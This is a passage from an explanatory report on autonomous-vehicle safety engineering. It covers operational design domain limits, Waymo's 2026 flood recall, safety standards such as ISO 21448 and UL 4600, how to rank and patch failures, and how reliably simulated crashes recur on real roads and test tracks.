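Weather controls are crude. A hypothetical company makes a million trips a year, 20,000 of them during flood alerts. One in 200 of the trips during alerts would encounter a flooded road, which makes 100 encounters, and the other 980,000 trips would add ten. Pausing service during alerts would avoid 100 of the 110 encounters, but it would also cancel 19,900 trips that would not have encountered a flooded road. The cars would still have to handle the remaining ten floods.

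When conditions change during a trip, the vehicle has to detect whether it has left its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides this task into steps for automated trucks that drive between depots. The truck must classify the conditions correctly, compare them with the permitted ones and recognise any mismatch as an exit from the ODD. It must then start a minimal risk manoeuvre, the actions that bring it to a minimal risk condition. Developers can check the classification step after release by tracking, for example, how often the truck fails to notice snow.

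A vehicle near the boundary of its ODD could cross in and out many times, a problem raised in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). Engineers usually handle this kind of switching with two thresholds. For example, a car might stop when rain exceeds 20 millimetres per hour and resume only when it drops below 15.

### Choosing where to stop

A vehicle that leaves its ODD during a trip has three main options:

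| Manoeuvre | What the vehicle must still be able to do | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop in lane | Brake and hold the lane for a few seconds | It stands in traffic |
| Pull over | Check beside and behind, find a space and move into it | It takes longer, and there may be no safe space |
| Leave the road | Drive to an exit, side street or car park | It stays in the dangerous conditions longest |

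The best way to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A car that has driven into heavier rain than its ODD allows may still have working sensors and be able to reach a car park, but one whose cameras have failed may only be able to brake to a stop in its lane.

It also depends on how long the vehicle will have to wait for help. Let m be the risk per second of driving on, a the risk per second of standing in the lane and b the risk per second of standing at the roadside. If pulling over takes T seconds longer than stopping in lane and the vehicle then waits W seconds, pulling over is safer when

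T < (a − b)W/m.

Suppose that, per second, waiting at the roadside is one-fifth as risky as waiting in the lane, and driving on is 50 times as risky as waiting in the lane. If help takes five minutes, the car should drive no more than about 5 extra seconds to reach the roadside. If help takes 54 minutes, the first estimate given to a stranded Waymo passenger in Atlanta, it can drive up to 52 extra seconds. But if the sensors have failed and driving on is 1,000 times as risky, even a 54-minute wait justifies less than 3 seconds of extra driving, and the car should usually stop where it is. These risks are invented, and a developer would have to estimate them for each type of road.

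A vehicle that starts its stopping manoeuvre early has more options. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety. It also describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict the vehicle, for example by slowing it down, before normal driving becomes unsafe.

The stopping place also has to be safe. The Atlanta passenger, AJC videographer Rachael Knudsen, said her car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A developer who bans driving through water therefore also has to ban stopping in it.

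### What remote staff can do

In remote assistance, a person advises the vehicle, for example by confirming that it may pass a stopped lorry, while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data connection. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes a combined design in which a remote driver handles some conditions that the ADS cannot. The service could then continue where the ADS alone would have to stop.

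Neither arrangement helps much in the last second before a crash. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the person needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 10 metres per second travels 18 metres before the person responds. The connection can also fail. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles resume driving after a minimal risk condition, lists both long interruptions and brief dead spots among the reasons a vehicle may have to stop. A remotely driven vehicle must therefore still be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre alone.

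Remote staff are more useful once the vehicle has stopped. Knudsen said that an agent twice had to reverse her car out of water, though it is unclear from her account whether the agent drove the car or instructed the software to do it.

A storm can overwhelm this kind of help because many vehicles need it at once. Suppose each of 500 cars normally needs three minutes of help every ten hours. That keeps two or three staff busy on average. If each car needs three minutes of help every half hour during a flood, 50 staff are busy. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a San Francisco passenger who could not reach support during a storm in November 2026 and guessed that too many others were calling. Reducing the fleet before a storm leaves more staff for each car still driving.

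### The flooded-road recall

Waymo used a limit of this kind after a flood in San Antonio, Texas, in 2026, having found the failure on the road rather than in simulation. The company gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The water swept the vehicle into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt (Clayton, 2026, *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service*).

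Waymo restricted its operations the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. On 24 April, its Safety Board reviewed the issue and decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Because the company owned every affected vehicle, it could apply these restrictions to all of them on 20 April without contacting owners or dealers.

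The filing describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop when a lane on a faster road is flooded and may be impassable. It gives no cause, which supports the argument that a company can restrict driving before it understands a failure. But according to the filing, the interim remedy only changed where and when the vehicles drove. A vehicle that encountered a flooded lane outside the restricted times and places could still have slowed without stopping.

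Clayton reports that another unoccupied Waymo vehicle had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio about two weeks before the same-day response. The filing's chronology begins on 20 April and doesn't mention this earlier incident, which may have involved a slower road or a different fault. Still, a broad limit on driving in flood-prone weather after the first incident might have prevented the second.

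On 11 May 2026, NHTSA replied to Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, noting that the remedy was still under development and requiring an amended report describing it. Ten days later, Waymo was still working on software updates for flooded roads, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The company does not appear to have published a final remedy by early December, more than seven months after the vehicle entered the creek.

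### When the vehicle does not recognise the condition

Critics point out that a vehicle can obey a limit only if something detects the forbidden condition, and the vehicle may be bad at detecting it. A rule against driving through floodwater won't help a car that can't see the water. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* warns that a vehicle that leaves its ODD without noticing may no longer be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if something else fails.

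Heavy rain in Atlanta tested Waymo's limit a month after the company introduced it. More than two inches fell during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May (AJC, 2026). Waymo said the flooding began before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. One of its vehicles needed recovery, and a handful of others were delayed.

Knudsen said her car drove into one flooded road at normal speed. If so, this may be a different failure from the one in San Antonio, where the vehicle detected the water and slowed down. Programming the software to stop for water it detects would fix the San Antonio failure but not a missed detection. A weather limit could prevent both, but only if it takes effect before the flood.

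Broad descriptions of the weather can also miss conditions that a neural network handles poorly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft landing, points out that the boundaries of an ODD do not always match those of the data that a learned component can handle. For example, a car's ODD might exclude heavy rain, while its vision system struggles with reflections on wet roads, which would remain after the rain stops and the car is allowed to drive again.

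Supporters of limits reply that the vehicle often doesn't have to recognise the dangerous condition itself. The map shows which roads lie under bridges, and a rain gauge can measure a downpour that blinds a camera. Some flood risks can be predicted days ahead. St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that Waymo agreed to stop driving in San Francisco from 23 November because of expected heavy rain and king tides (unusually high tides).

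Limiting where and when the vehicle drives is a good response to conditions that depend on the weather or the calendar, provided the company sets its threshold low enough. On Nov. 18, 2026, Waymo had tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but it didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). By 10:20, one of its cars had stopped in front of floodwater on Oak Street, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Unlike the car in San Antonio, this one did stop, but one case is not enough to show that Waymo has corrected the defect.

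The reply is much weaker for sudden, local hazards. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, and no forecast will predict it. AJC asked Waymo how a vehicle would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer. For these cases, a developer still has to make the vehicle better at detecting water and stopping, or add an independent check that can do both.

### When the limit replaces the repair

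A limit can also remove the pressure to repair the fault. Once the crashes stop, engineers may move on to other problems and leave the restriction in place for years. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that "short term, a pause is the responsible and right thing to do." In the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

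The cost of a limit partly counteracts this tendency. By late May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities because of storms and flooding, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. A company that earns its money from rides has a strong reason to end such pauses. A ban on one awkward junction costs almost nothing, so it is more likely to become permanent.

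Limits can also be lifted once a repair is ready. In a separate recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026). However, California later barred the company from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026).

A developer introducing a limit can decide at the same time what evidence would justify lifting it. For a failure found in simulation, part of that evidence can come from rerunning the scenarios that exposed it, along with new variations, on the repaired software. The developer can then reopen the excluded conditions a few roads at a time.

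Some limits should be permanent. Neither a robotaxi nor a human driver should drive through a flood deep enough to carry the car away. The fix is to make the robotaxi recognise the water and stop or take another route. Waymo's restriction also keeps cars off roads that are wet but passable, and only this much wider margin around the flood is temporary.

Keeping the cars away from floods also keeps the company from collecting the data it needs for that repair. Smith said Waymo would probably have to collect this data through a lot of driving, possibly with people at the wheel. A company can use human drivers for this without lifting the limit on its driverless service, but it has to send them out in weather that its driverless cars can't yet handle.

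## The case for changing the engineering process as well as the fault

A developer can retrain a driving policy, add a monitor or close a road without finding out how the flaw got into the vehicle. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of Edge Case Research have argued since 2016 that this is a mistake. They wrote in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) that software testing is too often "simply a bug hunt", and that a cycle of "test-fail-patch-test" will not be enough to deploy safe autonomous vehicles at scale. In their view, a failure is evidence that a requirement, a hazard analysis or a test plan was incomplete, and the developer should correct that first.

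*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash on a real road that illustrates the difference. A robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked the bus's front half, ignored its back half and drove into it. A patch might make the software handle articulated buses correctly. An engineer who agreed with Koopman and Wagner would also ask whether whoever wrote the requirements had assumed that vehicles don't bend, and would then test the software with trams and with lorries pulling trailers.

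The missing requirement is harder to find in a neural network because nobody wrote the network's requirements down. Koopman and Wagner call the training data its de facto requirements. A team that retrains on failed scenes, as RefineDrive does, therefore changes the requirements without stating what changed. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) suggest separately validating the requirements, the model of the environment, the software's correctness, its robustness and the choice of test scenarios. A team could also use this list to ask which of the five allowed a particular failure.

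### Known and unknown scenarios

The international standard ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262 by covering dangers that arise although no part has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (ISO, 2022). Such a danger arises when a circumstance, called a triggering condition, sets off a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the inaccurate recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. A developer can remove the insufficiency by repairing the software, or avoid the triggering condition by limiting where the car drives.

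The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Engineers have examined the scenario and the vehicle copes | Engineers know that the vehicle can fail here |
| Unknown | The vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked | The vehicle would fail, and nobody knows it |

Engineers try to reduce the number of known and unknown unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. A search in simulation can turn an unknown unsafe scenario into a known one, and a successful repair makes it safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates this search for a robot's navigation software. When a simulated layout makes the robot break a safety limit, the tool flags it as a previously unknown unsafe scenario, and engineers can modify the robot. Engineers can't tell from the number of flagged scenarios how many unsafe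 ones remain unknown.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the steps. Engineers specify the system, identify its hazardous behaviours and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the system can be safe enough without a change. If it can't, they have to modify it. ISO lists four kinds of measure:

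- System modification, which would include a corrected driving policy or an added monitor.
- Functional restriction, such as a narrower ODD.
- Handing over authority, for example to a human driver. This is no use in an empty robotaxi.
- Addressing misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

Engineers update the specification and design with the change, then repeat the analysis from there so that they can catch side effects such as needless braking at bus stops. A team that just patches the fault might retest only the original crash scenario.

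Once the analysis turns up nothing more to modify, the team tests the known scenarios. It must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, and the standard recommends methods such as long-term fleet testing for this. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this road testing and found none that could fully replace it. After release, the developer must keep monitoring vehicles in the field.

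Engineers can do much of this work before any crash. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applied the standard to a motorway trajectory planner, whose specification and design were revised as a result. The initial specification allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, which is typical of ice, and assumed reliable forecasts of other road users for the next six seconds. A few lines of arithmetic show that a car needs about 440 metres and 25 seconds to stop at that speed and friction. Unless another requirement limits speed when grip is low, the planner could detect a stationary queue too late for the car to stop.

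The June 2022 edition is still current. ISO is preparing a second edition and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

### Revising the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In a simple example from Koopman (2021), the main claim that the system avoids pedestrians rests on three smaller claims: it detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it detects, and stops if it can't manoeuvre. Tests, analysis and simulations provide the evidence for each.

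The simulated crosswalk collision would not disprove the claim about detection, since the car was measuring the pedestrian's position. But the policy did not respond to a person on the kerb until it was too late, so the claims about manoeuvring and stopping are false as written, and so is the main claim. The team has to find out why its evidence had supported these false claims. Perhaps every earlier test began with the pedestrian already in the road.

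UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking the safety case in this way. They attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as "the car misses no more than one pedestrian in 100,000". If the measured value crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Besides indicators that count past harm, such as crashes, developers also need ones that give early warning, such as unexpected activations of a fallback.

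*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team should respond when an indicator contradicts a claim in the safety case. The team looks for the root cause, then updates the safety case and its indicators, the operation of the fleet, and the system itself, including its training data. Restrictions on the fleet can range from lower speeds to grounding every vehicle. The indicators mostly use data from vehicles in service, but a failure in simulation can contradict the same claims before release, so it makes sense to treat it the same way.

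A claim in a safety case can be false even when all its indicators look normal, and a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for harm that occurs without earlier warning from the lower-level indicators, because such harm would show that those indicators need improving.

A company could also misuse the freedom that UL 4600 gives it. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means in it. After a failure, a team might change "avoids pedestrians" to "avoids pedestrians in daylight". That is a proper correction if the cars stop driving at night, but otherwise it makes the claim true without making the cars any safer.

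UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition of UL 4600, which added autonomous trucks in March 2023.

### Choosing which failures to treat

No team can treat every failure at once. ISO 26262 ranks hazards by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation) and controllability (whether someone could still prevent the harm). ISO 21448 lets engineers set aside a hazardous behaviour if each hazard it can create is either harmless or generally controllable. They can't set aside unintended braking, because the driver behind can't always avoid a collision.

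Controllability is a problem when nobody is driving. Koopman and Wagner suggested in 2016 that a fully autonomous vehicle might deserve no credit for it at all. That leaves severity, exposure and the likelihood that the vehicle fails once it is in the situation. The figures below are invented:

| Failure mode | Situations per million hours | Collisions per situation | Collisions per million hours | Share causing serious injury | Serious injuries per million hours |
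| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits pedestrian stepping off kerb | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Hits car cutting in on motorway | 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Scrapes parked car | 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 250 | 0.1% | 0.25 |

Scrapes account for 98% of the collisions but only a seventh of the serious injuries, so a team that ranked failures by collision count would start with the wrong ones. The cost of each remedy could still change the order, and fixing the scrapes first may be sensible if they need only a wider parking margin.

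A limit applied to each failure mode separately can also mislead. If the company accepts up to 1.2 serious injuries per million hours from any one mode, all three modes pass, even though they cause 1.75 in total. Koopman and Widen say that carmakers tend to judge hazards individually, and that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. UL 4600 highly recommends doing so.

The limit often comes from human driving. In an example from ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues discuss, an emergency braking system must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country travel 700 billion kilometres a year and have 350,000 such collisions, they have one every 2 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that mistaken braking is no more frequent than that, the developer would need about 6 million kilometres of driving without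 any.

### Comparing perception and policy failures

A model can help a team rank failures before it has any crash statistics. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that moves at random among eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often the car changes state. They classed accidents at the higher speed as serious and those at the lower speed as minor.

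They first let only perception fail, then only the driving policy. These are the worst results for each after 9,100 hours, which is slightly more than a year of non-stop driving:

| What fails | Assumed frequency | Chance of serious accident | Chance of minor accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 for a short time | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy | Fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, apparently per hour spent facing a hazard | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

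Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy. They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but in the table it is a factor of 12 for serious accidents and about 17 for minor ones. When they let both components fail together, the policy's failure rate after a correct detection again mattered most.

This is weaker evidence for working on the policy first than it looks. In the model, every policy failure is a crash, since a policy failure is defined as the step from a correctly detected hazard to an accident. A perception failure only delays detection, because the model assumes that the car always detects the hazard eventually and cannot crash before it does. Even if the car met only ten hazards an hour, it would overlook about 91 of them in 9,100 hours, yet its total chance of an accident over that time was about 0.2%. At most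 about one overlooked hazard in 40,000 therefore led to a crash. A team whose simulations show late detection leading to crashes more often than this should expect a different ranking.

The model's "driving policy" also includes any safety monitors, so the result doesn't show whether to correct the planner or add an independent check. Popov and colleagues had no data on the policy's failure rate, so they tried a range of values. They modelled only one hazard, a need to brake, and only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. Their comparison between driving conditions may be more useful. Perception failures did the most harm in fast driving between intersections, so they would improve perception there first, then in fast driving through intersections.

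### Why rare causes limit patching

Ranking works best when a few failure modes cause most of the harm. If thousands of modes each occur rarely, a team can fix every one it finds and barely reduce the total harm.

In a hypothetical example, vehicles A and B both fail ten times per million miles. Each goes through 5 million miles of testing, and its developer then perfectly repairs every failure mode that appeared.

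| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure modes at the start | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each mode | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Failures seen in testing | About 50 | About 50 |
| Failure modes repaired | Nearly always all 10 | About 50 |
| Failures per million miles before repairs | 10 | 10 |
| Expected failures per million miles after repairs | 0.07 | 9.95 |

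B's developer repaired five times as many failure modes but made the vehicle half a percent safer. Halving B's failure rate would take almost 700 million miles of testing. Together, the 50 repairs prevent one failure every 20 million miles, so a single regression that caused failures at that rate would cancel them out.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes a more extreme case in which 100,000 possible surprises each occur once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

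It is uncertain how closely real vehicles resemble B, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the term for a pattern in which rare causes make up much of the total. A developer can get some idea by checking its own records for repeated failures, since most of A's 50 failures are repeats and nearly all of B's are new. A team that still finds mostly new failures after months of testing should assume that many more remain.

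Simulation can hide this problem. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, describe the "pesticide paradox", in which debugging software until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find. New random variations of the same scenarios help a little, but they won't include an articulated bus if nobody has put one in the simulator.

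Koopman, Kane and Black also object to developers who stop counting a failure once they have fixed it. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars average at least 85 million miles per fatal crash, roughly the US figure for human drivers. To be 95% confident, it needs 255 million miles without a fatal crash, or 403 million miles if one occurs. A company that fixes the cause and leaves the crash out of the calculation is claiming the equivalent of 148 million miles of evidence it doesn't have. It also has to show that the fix worked and introduced no new fault.

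### The reply from those who patch

Developers who rely on patching can answer that they no longer have to wait years for rare failures. Ratiu and colleagues note that a company can monitor a connected fleet in real time and send out a software update before anyone is hurt. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles failure about every four and a half years, while a fleet of 100,000 would encounter one about every 67 days.

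However, the larger fleet has driven just as many miles by the time it meets the failure, and it will have had about as many other failures. Its developer learns sooner, but each lesson involves as much harm. Developers can learn with less harm from near misses. Koopman, Kane and Black themselves suggest that a developer could argue for safety by responding to near misses before a similar event causes harm. This works poorly when many cars meet the same problem on the same day, for example in a flood or when pedestrians wear Halloween costumes, because cars across the fleet can cause harm before anyone has written a fix.

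A developer can quickly simulate a billion miles of driving without endangering anyone, but someone still has to decide which rare events to include. Koopman, Kane and Black estimate that finding those events takes as much road driving as testing without simulation would, although human drivers can do much of it.

A better reply is that one repair can remove many failure modes, including some nobody has seen. If each of the 50 repairs to vehicle B also removed 99 related modes, its failure rate would fall by half. Some faults clearly share a cause. Koopman and Wagner report that tests with deliberately invalid inputs exposed robot software that mishandled special numerical values such as infinity. One rule for checking inputs could prevent that fault in many places. Retraining might have a similar effect if the network learns something general from its failures.

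The best argument for changing the process is that a corrected requirement also applies to scenarios that no test has covered. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many failure modes share a cause, and on whether retraining or a better requirement removes more of them. Nobody appears to have measured this for a commercial vehicle, and it would be hard to do because no company builds the same vehicle twice using different processes.

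People who favor patching the fault are right that changing the engineering process alone doesn't fix a vehicle. Waymo was right to restrict its fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood instead of waiting for a revised hazard analysis. Correcting the process first makes sense for a failure found in simulation before release, but after release the first step should be to protect people from the known failure.

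In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner still allow for patches, but they would base the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. According to Koopman, Kane and Black, repeated fixing works best when rigorous engineering has already made the system nearly perfect, provided the fixes don't substantially change its design. A driving policy that its developer retrains every few weeks may not meet that condition.

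## Does a failure in simulation justify a change?

When developers respond to a simulated crash by retraining a policy, adding a monitor, closing a road or rewriting a requirement, they assume that the crash could also happen on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways simulation can mislead. It can produce a failure that does not occur in reality, which is a false alarm, or miss a real failure, which leads to false confidence.

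A network can learn from any detail in a simulated crash, including the wrong ones, so retraining seems to need realistic crashes. A rough idea of the danger is enough for some monitors and ODD limits, but others depend on realism more than retraining does.

### Where simulated crashes go wrong

The search will make other road users do almost anything that leads to a crash. Naziri and Stocco try to prevent this by starting from near misses and changing only the closest road user, for example by replacing a car with another model or altering its steering. They treat the results as realistic because every change stays within CARLA's limits, but their tool picks the steering angle at random from the whole range CARLA accepts, which includes angles few real drivers would use in traffic.

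Simulated sensors can also be wrong in ways that matter. For example, Warner and colleagues did not model sensor errors that persist from one moment to the next in their truck experiment. A simulated laser scanner may return fewer points than a real one, and simulated camera images differ from photographs.

It is hard to tell from the size of such a difference whether it matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car only just stops. A car travelling at 15 metres per second gets 75 centimetres closer to a pedestrian if it starts braking 0.05 seconds late, which is one frame in many simulators.

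### Identical runs with different results

Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the CARLA simulator varied significantly between runs with identical starting conditions. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, and the researchers discarded them.

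Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1% and 74% of tests passed in some runs and failed in others, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one CARLA test, the car hit a cyclist in one run and avoided the cyclist in another, and both runs looked plausible. In a different test, the car drove normally in one run, but in another it left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building for no apparent reason. After a crash like that, an engineer should investigate the simulator before changing the driving policy.

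In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short CARLA scenes ten times each, and the results varied in 96 scenes (43.6%). This count includes scenes in which only the number of violations changed, so the share that switched between pass and fail may be lower. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results. In 217 scenes, the runs diverged within the first three sensor observations, so the main cause was probably how CARLA sets up a scene.

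In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenes gave varying results. The driving system and scenes also differed, so these results don't allow a fair comparison of the simulators. MetaDrive's scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists, so although the tests were almost perfectly repeatable, they could not produce some of the most serious crashes.

Flakiness affects both the decision to fix a failure and the test of whether the fix worked. Suppose a crash happens in 30% of identical runs. A developer changes the software, reruns the scene three times and sees no crash. Even if the change did nothing, this would happen 34% of the time (0.7³). The developer would need nine clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Amini and colleagues found that repeating each test and keeping the worst result exposed between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once. They also trained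 classifiers that can identify most flaky tests from a single run, which could help a developer choose which tests to repeat.

Discarding every flaky failure would be a mistake, because real vehicles also behave differently from run to run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot in which communication delays and changes in a neural network's computing time can alter the outcome of a test. A crash in three runs out of ten may mean that the car is driving too close to its limits, but 30% is not an estimate of how often it would crash in such situations on the road, since much of the variation comes from the simulator's software and not from a model of traffic.

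### Comparing two simulators

One way to check a failure is to replay it in a second simulator. In one example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system failed in two simulators and passed in a third.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, measured such disagreements by running each of 592 scenes in a fast simulator and a detailed one. The fast simulators gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users and used a simplified model of the car's motion. The detailed simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, modelled the physics more fully, and CARLA also simulated the laser scanner. The paired results agreed in 78.5% of scenes for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

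Most of this agreement came from scenes in which nothing went wrong. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenes, so when at least one showed a failure, both did only about 4–7% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that fewer than one in ten failures from the fast simulators recurred in the detailed ones. They also imply that false alarms were more common than missed failures, although the paper states that the fast simulators mostly erred by missing failures.

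SimFusion uses these paired results to train a classifier that predicts whether the two simulators will agree on a new scene. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the scene only in the fast simulator. Otherwise it uses the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues gave each method the same amount of time and then checked every failure from the fast simulators in the detailed ones:

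| Simulator used in the search | Confirmed failures, pedestrian crossing | Confirmed failures, cut-in | Confirmed failures, motorway lane change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

The figures here are averages over six searches. In the cut-in scene, the fast simulator ran more than 600 tests per search and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. SimFusion found more failures than the detailed simulator alone while using it 31% less often. But it found only 17% to 22% more than a version that chose between the simulators at random, so much of the gain seems to come from using both simulators.

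The procedure is better at catching false alarms than missed failures. SimFusion does not recheck scenes that pass in the fast simulator. When the researchers reran a sample of these in the detailed simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenes and 16% of the lane-change scenes failed. A "confirmed" failure is also only one that appeared in the detailed simulator. If both simulators let pedestrians move in impossible ways, for example, both can produce a crash that would never happen in reality.

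### Replaying failures on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is still the clearest comparison of simulation with a real car. The researchers built a simulated copy of a test track in California, where a car running Apollo turned right while a pedestrian crossed and hesitated. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests failed because the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, measured between their centres.

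They then staged seven of these tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but lay close to failures, and two had passed comfortably. The researchers ran each test several times:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe runs on the track | Safe runs on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed | 5 | 3 |
| Passed | 1 | 14 |

Five of the eight real-world runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and one ended in a collision. Only one of the 15 runs of scenarios that had passed was unsafe. A failure in this simulator was therefore a sign of real danger, but the estimate comes from two failures in a single scene, so it is weak evidence of how often failures would recur at another junction or with another car.

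Both simulated failures recurred on the track, one in two of its four runs and the other in three of four. A team that ran each test only once could easily have dismissed either failure as a false alarm. In another test, which had passed in simulation, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of the variation between runs came from the track equipment, because a person started the dummy pedestrian by hand when a countdown ended, and it did not always set off at the intended moment.

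The same unsafe outcome can also recur for a different reason. Two unsafe runs of the same test had different apparent causes, one in perception and the other in planning. Engineers need to know that the planner is at fault before they rewrite it, though they may be able to set a minimum distance for a monitor knowing only that the car gets too close.

Newer evidence of this kind is scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 made some direct comparison, but only eight of the 235 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Luo and colleagues compared simulation with a real vehicle in their track test of ReCogDrive, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

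### Failures that simulation cannot show

In the one unsafe track run of a test that had passed in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, measured from the car's centre, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Even a low rate of such cases matters because most simulated tests pass. If 1% of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes were dangerous in reality, they would include about 13 real failures. At the recurrence rate seen on the track, the roughly 26 simulated failures would include about 16.

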